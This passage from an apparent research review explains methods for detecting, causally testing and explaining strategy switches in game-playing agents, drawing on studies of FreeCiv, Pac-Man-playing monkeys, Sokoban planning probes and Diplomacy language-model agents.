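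With recordings of the experts, researchers can train an imitation model of each one and look up the probability it gives each of the agent's moves. This method uses all the agent's decisions instead of one quantity, and it takes the game state into account. For example, if Suomi's rule set, like any other, stops expanding when its island is full, a good model of it will give that pause a high probability.

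Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, use such probabilities to detect a switch while the game is still going on. If an assumed policy π gives probability p to the observed action, the error for that move is 1 − p. Even a player who follows π exactly will have some error whenever π leaves room for chance, so the program subtracts an allowance d after every move:

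d = α·e_f + (1 − α)·e_n

Here e_f is the average error of a player who follows π, and e_n is that of a player who picks at random among n actions, which is (n − 1)/n. The program keeps a running total of error minus allowance for each known policy and never lets it fall below zero. When the total for the assumed policy reaches a threshold, the program reports a switch and adopts the policy with the lowest total.

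Suppose π gives four actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Then e_f is 0.48 and e_n is 0.75. With α = 0.9, the allowance is 0.507, so the total tends to fall by 0.027 per move if the player follows π and rise by 0.243 if the player moves at random. With α = 0.99, these become a fall of only 0.003 and a rise of 0.267. The higher α detects a switch slightly sooner, but if the total rises by chance while the player is still following π, it takes about ten times as long to fall back. If π is completely random, the total never changes and the method can't detect a switch.

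Mridul and colleagues tested the detector in a grid world where two predators hunt two prey. Predator B switched prey every 100 steps, and predator A had to infer B's current target from its moves. With the detector, A averaged 89.97 points per episode, compared with 60.14 for a version trained by ordinary reinforcement learning that used only the current state. At higher values of α, the detector identified B's policy correctly more often. However, the detector had both of B's policies in memory, and B always followed one of them.

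In *Coordination With Humans Via Strategy Matching* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2022), an agent plays the cooking game Overcooked with a human partner. It assigns weights to several strategies instead of choosing one. The weights depend on how well each strategy has predicted the partner's moves, with recent moves counting most, so they can shift during a game. In a study with 125 people, teams performed better with this agent than with a standard one in two of five kitchens and cooperated more smoothly in three. The study measured teamwork and did not deliberately introduce strategy changes to test whether the weights followed them.

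### Weighing a switch with a hidden Markov model

If a researcher assigns each move based only on which expert gives it the higher probability, an agent will seem to switch constantly. A hidden Markov model prevents this by penalizing switches. Under this model, the agent follows one expert at each move, the record doesn't show which, and the agent stays with the same expert from one move to the next with a certain probability.

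Suppose that an agent makes five moves, and that the models of experts A and B give them these probabilities:

| Move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Under B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first three moves fit A better, and the last two fit B better. Suppose that at each of the four steps between the five moves, the agent has a 0.9 chance of staying with the same expert and a 0.1 chance of switching. The agent is equally likely to start with either expert, so the starting chance is the same for every explanation and we can leave it out of the calculation.

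| Explanation | Probability of the moves | Probability of staying or switching | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A throughout | 0.0018 | 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 | 0.00118 |
| B throughout | 0.0030 | 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 | 0.00197 |
| A for three moves, then B | 0.0450 | 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.0729 | 0.00328 |

The moves are 15 times as likely if the agent switched strategies as if it played B throughout. But a switch is nine times less likely than staying, so the overall odds favor a switch by only 15/9, or about 1.7 to 1. If the chance of staying were 0.99, a switch would be 99 times less likely than staying, and the odds would favor B throughout by 6.6 to 1. Five moves are therefore weak evidence, and the conclusion depends on how often agents are assumed to switch.

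A longer record helps distinguish a switch from A to B from following B throughout only if the extra moves come before the switch. Two more early moves like the first, each three times as likely under A as under B, would raise the odds favoring a switch over B throughout to 15 to 1. More moves after the switch would not affect this comparison, because the agent is following B by then under both explanations, but they would count against A throughout.

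CUSUM, a classic method of change-point detection, can signal a switch from A to B without ruling out the strongest rival explanation here, that the agent followed B all along. In its simplest form, CUSUM assumes the agent starts with A. After each move, it adds the logarithm of the move's probability under B divided by its probability under A, and resets the sum to zero whenever it becomes negative. The last two of the five moves are each five times as likely under B as under A, so the sum after the fifth move is log 25. With a threshold of log 20, this would set off an alarm, but CUSUM tests only whether the agent has stopped following A.

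The most probable explanation can also be more likely wrong than right. There are 32 ways to assign five moves to two experts. Adding up the probabilities of those that include a switch gives a 69 percent chance that the agent switched at least once, but the most probable assignment, a single switch after move three, has only a 32 percent chance of being correct. Researchers should therefore report how uncertain the timing is, especially if they want to link a switch to an event in the game.

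For long records, the Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable sequence without listing every possible one, and the Baum–Welch algorithm estimates the model's probabilities from the data. Zhao and colleagues used both to find the strategies in recorded Overcooked games. They first reduced each team's sequence of tasks to a simpler sequence of hidden conditions, then grouped teams with similar sequences.

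Researchers also have to choose how many strategies to allow. Allowing more never worsens the fit to the training data, so *Inferring Strategies from Observations in Long Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Experiments* (2022) compares models with one to four hidden conditions by how well they predict test data.

The chance of staying with the same strategy should suit the length of the game. At 0.9, an agent would switch about once every ten moves, or nearly 30 times in a 287-turn game of FreeCiv. *Agents and Devices* (2018), which presents a method for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour, sets the chance of a switch at step t to 1/(t + 1), so it falls over time. If the agent never switches, allowing for switches then makes the record at most t + 1 times less probable. After 100 steps, that limit is 101, compared with about 38,000 for a fixed 0.9 chance of staying. The falling rate makes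 late switches harder to detect, so it suits agents that settle on a plan.

### Adding a "neither expert" model

A comparison of only two models has to assign every move to A or B, even if neither fits. Suppose that an agent has ten legal moves each turn, and that each move it makes has a probability of 0.05 under A and 0.02 under B. After ten moves, the record is about 9,500 times as likely under A as under B. But a player who chose at random would make each of those moves with a probability of 0.1. The record is therefore about 1,000 times as likely under random play as under A, so the agent is clearly not playing like either expert.

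The remedy is to add a third model for "neither expert", preferably trained on many other competent players. The agent then counts as following A only if its moves fit A better than they fit players in general. Random play would be the easiest choice, but almost any sensible move is more probable under a skilled player than under random play, so an agent could count as "like A" just for playing well.

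The third model, "neither", can change the result of the five-move example. If the chance of staying remains 0.9, the chance of switching to each of the other two models is 0.05, and B throughout is now 1.2 times as probable as the switch. If the "neither" model gives every move a probability of 0.3, the products are 0.00197 for B throughout, 0.00164 for the switch and 0.00159 for neither expert throughout, so the record is only weak evidence for any one of them over the others.

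A simpler alternative is to look only for the point where the agent stops playing like A. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (2026) uses a version of CUSUM that mixes predictions fitted to recent stretches of data, so it needs no model of what comes after a change. The paper applies it to changes in a pole-balancing task, but the same approach could detect a switch from A's strategy to one that no known expert plays.

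Models of human choices sometimes include a similar option. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) models people as alternating between an "engaged" strategy, which uses what they have learned about rewards, and a "lapsed" one, which doesn't. Without the lapsed strategy, the model would have to treat lapses of attention as part of the person's strategy.

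### Finding strategies without labelled experts

Without recordings of the experts, researchers can look for recurring patterns in the agent's own games. Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022) did this with small StarCraft II battles in *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*. They recorded 1,000 games each by a hand-written expert program, an agent trained by reinforcement learning and an agent that acted at random. They described each moment with 51 features, such as whether enemy units were defending the command centre and whether the agent's troops were advancing.

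The method summarises which situations occurred in a game and which actions tended to follow one another, then groups similar games. It found four clusters each for the hand-written expert and the trained agent, though one of the trained agent's clusters contained only two games. A second program then searched for logical formulas that held in many of a cluster's games but few of the random agent's. For example, one formula described aircraft attacking the command centre until it fell. It held in every game in one of the expert's clusters and in almost none of the random agent's games.

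Sequeira and colleagues knew the expert's rules, so they could check the formulas against them, and the two matched well. But the expert was a single program that used the same six if-then rules in every game. It attacked with aircraft only if it had them, and it attacked the command centre directly when the path was clear and the centre was undefended. The four clusters largely reflect different battles, so finding several strategies in an agent's games does not prove that the agent has several policies.

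The method groups whole games, so it can't locate a switch within one. To find switches, researchers could cut the games into shorter stretches, group the stretches, and see which games change groups from one stretch to the next. They would still need to check whether the situation in the game had changed first.

Sequence alignment, a technique for comparing strands of DNA, can also find short sequences of events that lead to a goal. In *Strategy Extraction in Single-agent Games*, Vadakattu, Blom and Pearce (2023) compared games in which a trained agent achieved a goal with games in which a random agent didn't. They scored each event by subtracting the share of unsuccessful games that contained it from the share of successful games that did. They dropped events that scored below 0.1, then aligned pairs of successful games to find which of the remaining events occurred in the same order in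 both.

In a version of Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts, the method found "collect a power-up, then kill a ghost" in all 50 runs. It also found false patterns. In 88 percent of runs on a dungeon game, it found "collect the key, then kill a monster", although the player kills monsters with weapons and needs the key only for the door. Well-trained agents often do both and random agents often do neither, so the two events are correlated.

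More data reduced this problem but did not remove it. With ten games of each kind, the key had an average score of 0.75 for killing a monster. The score fell to 0.19 with 50 games and was 0.22 with 200, still above the cut-off. Comparing the agent with other competent agents would probably remove more of these false patterns than comparing it with random play.

In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) express strategies as rules that people can read. Each rule states conditions that a position and a move must meet. For example, a rule could describe a fork, where a piece moves to a square and attacks two enemy pieces from there. Their program learned such rules for chess from 1,297 moves by beginners. On 100 positions held out from training, the learned rules imitated beginners better than random moves did.

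This is a low standard, and the researchers did not look for switches. But each rule applies only in some positions, and they measured the share of positions it covers separately from how well it performs in them. With such rules for each expert, researchers could leave a move unassigned when no expert's rule applied.

### Monkeys playing Pac-Man

The most thorough attempt to find strategy switches in play comes from neuroscience. In *Monkey plays Pac-Man with compositional strategies and hierarchical decision-making*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained two macaques to play the game with a joystick, rewarding them with fruit juice. When the player eats a special pellet called an energizer, the ghosts become harmless for 14 seconds and the player can eat them. The data include 3,217 games and almost 900,000 joystick movements.

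The researchers described the monkeys' play with six simple strategies. "Local" goes for nearby rewards, "global" for the parts of the maze with the most pellets, "energizer" for the nearest energizer, and "approach" for the ghosts. Two "evade" strategies each avoid one of the two ghosts. Each strategy gives every direction a value. The model multiplies these values by the strategies' weights and adds them up, and directions with higher totals are more probable. To let the weights change, the researchers used both a change-point method and move probabilities:

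1. Cut the record wherever Pac-Man changed direction or ate a ghost or an energizer, and estimate the weights in each piece.
2. Merge neighbouring pieces into a chosen number of segments so that the weights within each segment are as similar as possible.
3. Estimate the weights again for each segment.
4. Repeat with 2 to 20 segments, and keep the number that makes the monkey's moves most probable.

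In one example, a monkey grazed on nearby pellets, went for an energizer as the ghosts closed in, hunted the ghosts, and then returned to the pellets. Across all the data, the model correctly predicted 90.7 percent of one monkey's moves and 90.0 percent of the other's, compared with 80.6 and 82.5 percent for a single fixed set of weights. One strategy usually dominated, with an average weight of about 0.9, although the method allowed any mixture. The researchers labelled the strategy "vague" when the top two weights differed by less than 0.1.

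The comparison somewhat favours the switching model, because that model estimates new weights for every segment with no penalty for adding segments. The procedure also starts at two segments, so it always divides the record, although the same strategy may dominate both segments. However, Yang and colleagues tested the method on simulated play with known weights, and it recovered them.

A fixed policy could also produce much of the switching. The monkeys tended to use the local strategy when many pellets were nearby and to hunt ghosts when harmless ones were close, and a policy that uses only the current state can do both. Yang and colleagues tested two models that choose directions directly from game features, and these predicted only 67 and 62 percent of moves. But one model was linear, and the other was a small neural network whose activation function made it linear too. The researchers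 acknowledge that a more flexible fixed policy might have done much better.

The monkeys' gaze and pupil size make the strategy switches inferred from their joystick movements more convincing. The monkeys looked at the ghosts most while using the approach strategy. Their pupils widened briefly around switches both from local to global and from global to local, so no single change in the game, such as running out of nearby pellets, can explain the widening. Their pupils did not widen when a switch passed through a vague period.

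Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Language Model of Problem Solving in Humans and Macaque Monkeys*, tested the fixed-policy explanation more directly, with 34 people and the two monkeys. They turned each game into a sequence of strategies and asked whether the previous strategy helped to predict the next one, given the game state. If players only react to the state, the previous strategy should not help. The researchers searched for pairs of strategies that occurred together more often than the state could explain, then for longer sequences. When they tested the method on artificial data, it recovered the patterns they had built in.

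Both monkeys had several such pairs, including "energizer, then approach", which suggests that they planned the hunt before eating the energizer. Sequences of three or more strategies made up about 5 percent of patterns for the monkeys, 3.5 percent for the seven weaker human players and 20 percent for the 27 stronger ones. Tianming Yang, who leads the research, says in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Using Pac-Man to reveal how we make decisions* (2026) that monkeys typically plan only about two steps ahead.

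This is better evidence of planning than the success of the switching model, but it relies on a complete description of the game state. If the description omits something that lasts for several seconds, such as the direction a ghost is moving, the previous strategy may help predict the next one just because it carries that missing information.

A more recent preprint, *Adaptive problem solving in the primate frontal cortex*, reports that monkeys' choices in a maze task were inconsistent with any single fixed strategy. This suggests that the monkeys didn't always use one simple method, but it doesn't by itself rule out a fixed policy that can use different methods in different mazes.

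### Controls against false switches

A flexible method can find a switch in almost any long game. With eleven experts and 287 turns, there are 31,460 ways to describe a game as a single switch from one expert to another, and the best of them may fit well by chance. Researchers therefore need to fit their models on some games and test them on others. They should first check that the expert models can tell the experts apart in new games, because a model that has memorised its training games will make its expert look more distinctive than they are. They should then test how well the switching model predicts the agent's moves in new games, using only earlier moves to estimate which expert the agent is following.

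The switching model should be compared mainly with a single fixed policy trained to predict the agent's moves from the current state alone. As with the chess models of individual players, evidence accumulates over many moves, so even a slightly better prediction per move can strongly favour the switching model if the improvement is consistent in new games. If the fixed policy predicts equally well, the recorded play is not evidence of switches beyond what the state explains. Even if the switching model predicts clearly better, the agent may only be remembering something about the game, and finding out what causes the change requires an intervention.

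The rival policy must be flexible enough to make the test fair. The linear models of the monkeys' play were probably too weak for this. A large network trained on thousands of the agent's games would be a much stronger rival.

Researchers can measure how reliable a detector is by planting switches in games. They let expert A's program play to a certain turn and expert B's program continue from the same position, then check whether the detector finds the switch and how close its estimate is to the actual turn. They also need complete games by A and by B to count false alarms. The planted switches should include difficult cases, such as similar experts, gradual changes and short stretches. The predators in Mridul and colleagues' test had only two clearly different aims and kept to each for at least 100 steps, so success there is weak evidence that a detector can handle harder cases.

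These error rates are needed to interpret any count of switches. Suppose a detector finds 90 percent of planted switches and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of games without one. If it reports a switch in 20 of the FreeCiv agent's 110 test games, the most likely number of games with a real switch is about 11, because the detector would find about ten of those and raise about ten false alarms in the other 99. If it reports a switch in 11 games, all 11 could be false alarms.

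The count should also show whether the same switch recurs in similar situations. Yang and colleagues identified about 950 cases in which the monkeys hunted ghosts immediately after eating an energizer and about 3,250 in which they didn't. Comparing the two groups showed that when the monkeys hunted, they had already begun to approach the ghosts before eating the energizer. A single well-chosen game would not have been enough to establish this pattern.

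A pattern that recurs within only a few games is weaker evidence. In *Use Bag-of-Patterns Approach to Explore Learned Behaviors of Reinforcement Learning*, Alicioglu and Sun (2024) analysed two agents playing the tennis-like game Pong. Over two games, one agent scored 38 of its 42 points with the ball following the same path, while keeping its paddle almost still. The researchers call this a learned winning strategy. But both games were against the same built-in opponent, which may have kept returning the ball in the same way, so the pattern could disappear against another opponent.

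## Finding what causes a switch

A detector may find that an agent changed strategy on turn 120 without showing why it changed then. In most FreeCiv games, territory, population, technology and the turn number all rise together, so each would predict the switch about equally well. To separate their effects, researchers have to change one and hold the others constant.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in sorting evidence about neural networks into three levels. Association concerns what tends to occur together. Intervention concerns what happens when a researcher changes something, and p(y | do(x = x′)) is the probability of output y when the researcher sets x to x′. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular case, such as this game if the agent had owned less land. Recorded play provides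 only associations, but the other two levels are unusually easy to study in games because a researcher can restore a saved position, change it, and replay from there with the same random numbers.

### Changing the game

An experiment on the turn-120 switch could have four steps:

1. Save the game on turn 100, including anything the agent keeps in memory.
2. Replay it many times without changes to see how much the timing of the switch varies by chance.
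3. Change one feature, such as the amount of unclaimed land, and replay it the same number of times.
4. Compare the turns on which the switch occurs, using the same detector for both versions.

Suppose the timing has a standard deviation of 12 turns. With 100 replays of each version, the standard error of the difference is 12 × √(2/100), or about 1.7 turns, so a shift of five turns would be strong evidence that land matters. With ten replays of each, the standard error is 5.4 turns, so the same shift could easily be chance. At the FreeCiv study's pace, 200 replays of 40 turns each would take about nine to fourteen days on one machine. The researchers would then need to repeat the test from other saved games, in case the first was unusual.

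Land could also affect the switch indirectly. An agent with more land may grow richer, learn technologies sooner and switch earlier, even if its policy ignores land. One way to check is to look at the agent's next decision, before the extra land has had other effects. Another is to change only what the agent observes. For example, McGrath and colleagues describe AlphaZero's network as receiving the total number of moves as a separate input from the board. Changing that number alone would show whether the network plays differently just because it is late in the game.

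Some changes create positions that could never occur. An agent with the population of turn 200 and the technology of turn 20 is in a situation unlike anything in its training, so its response may reveal little about normal play. Small changes are less likely to cause this problem, as are comparisons between real positions that differ mainly in one feature.

A successful experiment of this kind identifies what the switch depends on, but it does not show that the agent represents strategies. For example, a player using the three-integer rule for Pig holds with 60 points and a turn total of 24 when the opponent has 70 points, but rolls if a researcher raises the opponent's score to 71. The researcher has found the exact cause of an apparent switch from cautious to bold play, although the player followed one rule throughout.

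Researchers have mostly used changes like these to explain single moves. They look for a similar state in which the agent would have acted differently. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied such methods only to simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. A strategy switch is harder to study because the outcome to explain is a long stretch of play.

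### Maps of Atari networks

Looking inside the network can suggest what to change. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) mapped the internal activity of networks that play Atari games. They recorded 512 numbers from the network's last hidden layer for each of 120,000 game states, then used t-SNE to place states with similar numbers close together on a map.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy rows of bricks. A good plan is to dig a tunnel through one side so the ball can get above the bricks and destroy many of them safely. The network's activity stayed in one group of regions on the map while the agent dug a tunnel on the left, and moved to another group once the tunnel was open. In Pac-Man, the agent collected the four bonus items in the corners in a regular order.

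The maps also revealed an incomplete strategy in Seaquest, where a submarine collects divers and must surface for oxygen. If the agent had picked up a diver, it usually kept shooting at enemies until its oxygen ran low, then surfaced to refuel. It never collected more than two divers, although surfacing with six earns a large bonus. It scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts.

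Zahavy and colleagues also wrote a program that grouped states by the network's activity while keeping consecutive states together. It found most of the same phases in Breakout without human help.

The agent may only be reacting to the visible tunnel in these phases, even though they look like strategies. The researchers described the networks' activity without changing it. A simple test would restore a Breakout position with an open tunnel and fill the tunnel with bricks. If the agent starts digging again, the bricks control the change of behaviour. A second test would alter only the score shown on the screen, because Zahavy and colleagues found that the network's predictions depended partly on those digits.

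### What a probe can show

A probe tests whether a simple classifier can read a named concept from the network's activity, whereas a map may show groups of states that nobody can name. To study a strategy switch, researchers would label moments in many games by strategy, "A" or "B", then train the probe on some games and test it on others. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activity value by a weight and add the results. Such a simple classifier has little capacity to work out the answer itself, so if it succeeds, the network's activity probably already contained the information in an accessible form.

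But a probe may appear to detect strategy even if the network doesn't represent it. If every switch falls between turns 90 and 110 of a 287-turn game, a probe that uses only the turn number can place the switch at turn 100 and be right on at least 96 percent of turns. Researchers should therefore compare the probe trained on the network's activations with one that receives only the turn number and the raw game state, and test both on turns when either strategy could be in use.

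For AlphaZero, McGrath and colleagues added a control with random labels to their comparison with the raw board. The board comparison is necessary because a network can make the information about a position easier to read or lose some of it, but cannot add any.

Probes can detect some concepts even in an untrained network. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, trained agents on small chessboards and probed them with 500,000 positions per concept. On the 6×6 board, probes could detect a material advantage and an available checkmate before training. The researchers attribute this to the network being larger than their other one and having connections that carry information past some layers. Random labels gave scores near zero, so that control alone would not have revealed that these concepts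 were detectable without training.

A weak probe result is also hard to interpret. The agent for the 4×5 board drew almost all its games against itself, which is the result of perfect play, yet the probes found only a weak signal for whether the player was in check. Hammersborg and Strümke suggest that the agent needed this information less on such a small board. It might also have stored the information in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

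### Changing a plan in Sokoban

Researchers test whether a network uses the information by changing the network's activity and watching what the agent does. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent has a memory but no built-in planning component.

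The researchers trained probes to predict, for every square, from which direction the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board. Together, the predictions for all squares formed routes from boxes to targets. When they made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the agent was still working out its route.

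The probes also gave the researchers a way to change the route. A linear probe has a list of weights w for each answer, such as "never" or "from the left". Adding w to a square's activity g makes the probe more likely to give that answer:

g′ = g + w

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route, which it would not normally choose. As a control, they made edits of similar size with random weights. The table gives success rates in percent for 200 levels of each type.

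| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The control is essential because random edits sent the agent along the long route about 30 percent of the time. Edits using the probe's weights worked much better, which is strong evidence that the agent uses the information the probe detects to choose its route.

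However, the researchers repeated the "never" edits on every step, so the results do not show whether the agent would have kept to the new route after a single edit. Testing a single edit would be important for studying a strategy switch, because if the network stores "strategy B" in its memory, one edit should change many later moves. If the effect disappears as soon as the editing stops, the edit may only be pushing the agent towards particular moves.

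An agent can replace one plan with another without holding both and choosing between them. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also found that editing the planned box moves changed the agent's later actions, and that the agent sometimes revised its plan. But it found no evidence that the agent holds several plans at once or has a mechanism for comparing their values. Bush and colleagues see signs that the agent evaluates its plans in levels where it drops an unworkable route, though these are selected examples. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) goes further than either study by identifying where the network stores the plan and which of its weights extend it, so researchers can read the plan without training a probe.

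Bush and colleagues also tested the agent on levels where walls appeared or disappeared during play, and they show examples of its internal plan changing in response. This combines the two kinds of experiment, because they changed the game and observed the effect inside the network.

### Testing a strategy representation

The same approach could test whether an agent represents the strategies of experts A and B. Researchers would add B's representation before the usual switch to see whether it is sufficient to make the agent play like B early. They would also remove it at the usual time to see whether it is necessary for the switch. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses both tests on a language model trained in mathematics.

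A more demanding test copies activity from one game into another. Suppose the agent reaches nearly the same position in two games but is following A in the first and B in the second. Researchers copy the activity they think represents the strategy from the second game into the first. If they have found the right part of the network, the agent should now play like B while still responding correctly to the first game's board. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) describes the general method, in which researchers state beforehand what the network should do after a variable's value is changed. For a whole strategy, the prediction should cover several kinds of decision. If an edit made the FreeCiv agent build more cities but left its taxes and research unchanged, researchers would have found a control for expansion rather than for Suomi's strategy.

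Researchers can replace activity in the network with zeros, an average, or activity from another game. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess reasoning, uses six types of intervention because earlier work found that this choice can change the conclusion. For example, zeros may put the network in a condition that never occurs in play, so a collapse in performance would not prove that the removed activity represented a strategy.

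A removal can also fail because the network has a backup. This happened in an experiment with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent avoids obstacles to reach a coin. Researchers used attribution, which estimates how much each part of a network's activity contributes to an output, to find the features that detect particular hazards. They then edited the network's weights to make it blind to buzzsaws and tested it on 10,000 levels. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, while losses to enemies hardly changed, so the edit had affected the right ability. But the original network lost 32.2 percent of levels to buzzsaws when the researchers made them invisible in the game, so the edited network evidently had other ways to detect them.

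Without the edit, the attribution would have been much weaker evidence. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents* warns that attribution can give misleading explanations of an agent's behaviour and recommends using it mainly to form hypotheses.

### Finding and controlling subgoals

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) came closest to isolating a strategy variable, in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They trained networks to predict the next action in recordings of expert agents visiting coloured locations in a particular order. One set of tasks took place in a grid world and the other used a simulated four-legged robot. The recordings did not include rewards or labels showing which location an agent was heading for.

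In the grid world, a linear probe could still read the current subgoal from the network's activity. Its predictions improved as the network received more of the agent's moves. This makes sense because inferring where an agent is going helps a network predict the agent's next step.

Kobayashi and colleagues then trained a small controller for each subgoal. Each controller changes the activity e at one layer to e + Ue, where U is a table of learned numbers. With the "blue" controller active, the network produced the moves needed to reach blue. Activating the controllers in turn made the network complete longer sequences of subgoals, in orders that were not in its training data. The probe worked well from the middle of the network to the end, but the controllers worked best near the middle, so the layer where a goal is easiest to read may be a poor place to change it.

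They also replaced the labelled controllers with a "metacontroller" that had to discover the subgoals itself. At each step, it combines a new controller code with the previous one:

new code = β × proposed code + (1 − β) × previous code

The network keeps its current subgoal when β is near 0 and switches when β is near 1. Although the metacontroller received no labels and no direct penalty for switching often, β stayed near 0 for long stretches and jumped towards 1 almost exactly when the expert changed subgoals. This happened only if the original network had been trained first and then left unchanged. When the researchers trained both networks together, the metacontroller usually switched once at the beginning and never again.

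The result shows that a network trained only by imitation can contain goals that last for many moves and can be turned on and off from outside. It is weaker evidence that the original network has its own switch, because β belongs to the added metacontroller. During its training, the metacontroller could also see the whole recording, including the expert's later actions. Heading for a blue square is a much simpler goal than following Suomi's approach to an empire.

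The researchers also tried ordinary reinforcement learning on the new tasks, starting from the imitation network. Randomly varying single moves produced a successful sequence only about once in a million attempts, and training failed. Training succeeded when the agent instead learned which controllers to activate. This supports the earlier suspicion that an agent may fail to discover a useful change of strategy if it varies only one move at a time.

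### Explaining changes in Diplomacy play

Larger agents have too many possible concepts for researchers to write a probe for each. Researchers can instead use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activity as a much longer list of numbers, only a few of which are nonzero at a time. Each entry in the list, called a feature, often corresponds to an idea people can recognise.

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used one to study a language model learning Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and compete for territory. They gave transcripts of the agent's games to a different language model and recorded which of about 262,000 features became active. Because they didn't examine the agent's own network, the features describe its messages and written reasoning but cannot show what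 mechanism produced them.

The researchers looked for features that became more or less common over 25 rounds of training. For example, the agent increasingly adopted the persona of Napoleon and proposed dividing the map into "your area" and "my area". These are changes between versions of the agent, not switches within a game, but the study is still useful because it tested whether the explanations helped anyone.

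Yan and colleagues compared single features, groups of related features, and explanations that a language model wrote after reading summaries of the games. Three experts rated whether each explanation was helpful. Separately, other language models had to say which of two short excerpts came from later in training, with and without the explanation.

| Source of explanation | Experts' average rating (0 to 1) | Share that significantly improved the models' answers |
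|---|---|---|
| Groups of features | 0.85 | 90% |
| Single features | 0.63 | 45% |
| Summaries by a language model | 0.90 | 21% |

The experts gave their highest ratings to the explanations that were least often useful in the test. This may be partly because the summaries describe long-term plans, which are hard to see in an excerpt of about 250 words or word fragments.

In another study, 32 people tried the same task with 18 of the explanations. The explanation about dividing the map raised their accuracy by 52 percentage points, and the one about imperial role-play raised it by 35. An explanation about switching to foreign languages lowered accuracy by 28 points, partly because some of the excerpts contained no examples. Each explanation received only about 15 of the 277 responses, so the individual figures are uncertain.

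The researchers then added ten of the behaviours to the instructions of an untrained agent. Its average score rose 14.2 percent, from 38.2 to 43.65. They report ten games per condition and a p-value of 0.006, but that p-value matches 20 games per condition. With ten, the same averages and standard deviations give a p-value between 0.05 and 0.07. The test also added all ten behaviours together, so it can't show which ones helped. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they left most causal relationships untested.

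### Do explanations help people predict an agent?

Yan and colleagues asked people to recognise a stage of training, but someone playing with or against an agent has more need to know what it will do next. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether 29 people could predict this in a simulated search-and-rescue task. One type of agent cleared rubble as soon as it found any, and another explored every room first.

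One study trained a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to reproduce the agent's choices. For each move, a language model turned the relevant branch into an explanation. The method required only recordings of the agent's states and actions.

People predicted the next move better with these explanations. Their odds of being correct were about four times as high as with no explanation, which would raise an accuracy of 50 percent to 80 percent. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people given a human expert's explanations. The odds were also about 14 times as high as with explanations that a language model wrote from examples of the agent's moves. These figures suggest that people predicted less accurately with the explanations written from examples than with none. People still liked those explanations about as much as the better ones.

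The weaker explanations failed because some moves fit both types of agent, and the language model tended to assume that the agent was clearing rubble. When the agent was really exploring, explanations based on examples of moves identified its strategy in none of 20 ambiguous cases, while those based on the decision tree did so in 90 percent. An explanation of a FreeCiv game could go wrong in the same way if its writer already believed that cautious play must come from Tatamo.

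*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) distinguishes explanations of single decisions from summaries of a whole policy. A summary can mislead by leaving out how choices fit together. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people answered questions about a team of agents. They did better with a summary of how the agents coordinated than with one that showed each agent's most likely task sequence separately. Those separate sequences might never occur together, just as a FreeCiv agent's most common opening and most common endgame might come from different games.

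In *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), Pandya, Zhao and colleagues had a robot explain its strategy to human partners by showing a few "landmark" moments that every game with that strategy passes through. They analysed results from 43 people in two tasks. In a maze where each partner had to open doors for the other, people who saw the landmarks finished their first game faster than people who received no explanation. Ordinary videos of the strategy brought no significant improvement. In a simpler task of avoiding collisions, all the explanations helped.

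The benefit did not extend to a new partner that chose a strategy at random without explaining it. Pandya and colleagues suggest that everyone had practised enough by then to adapt. The researchers measured how well people cooperated but did not ask them to predict the robot's moves.

Showing people an alternative course of events can also help. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), a program generated an earlier situation that would have led the agent to act as the user expected. People who saw it were better at finding what in the environment had caused the agent to fail. *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a system that can compare an agent's trajectory with that of a completely different policy. In FreeCiv, such a comparison could show how a game would have continued if the agent had kept fewer than ten cities.

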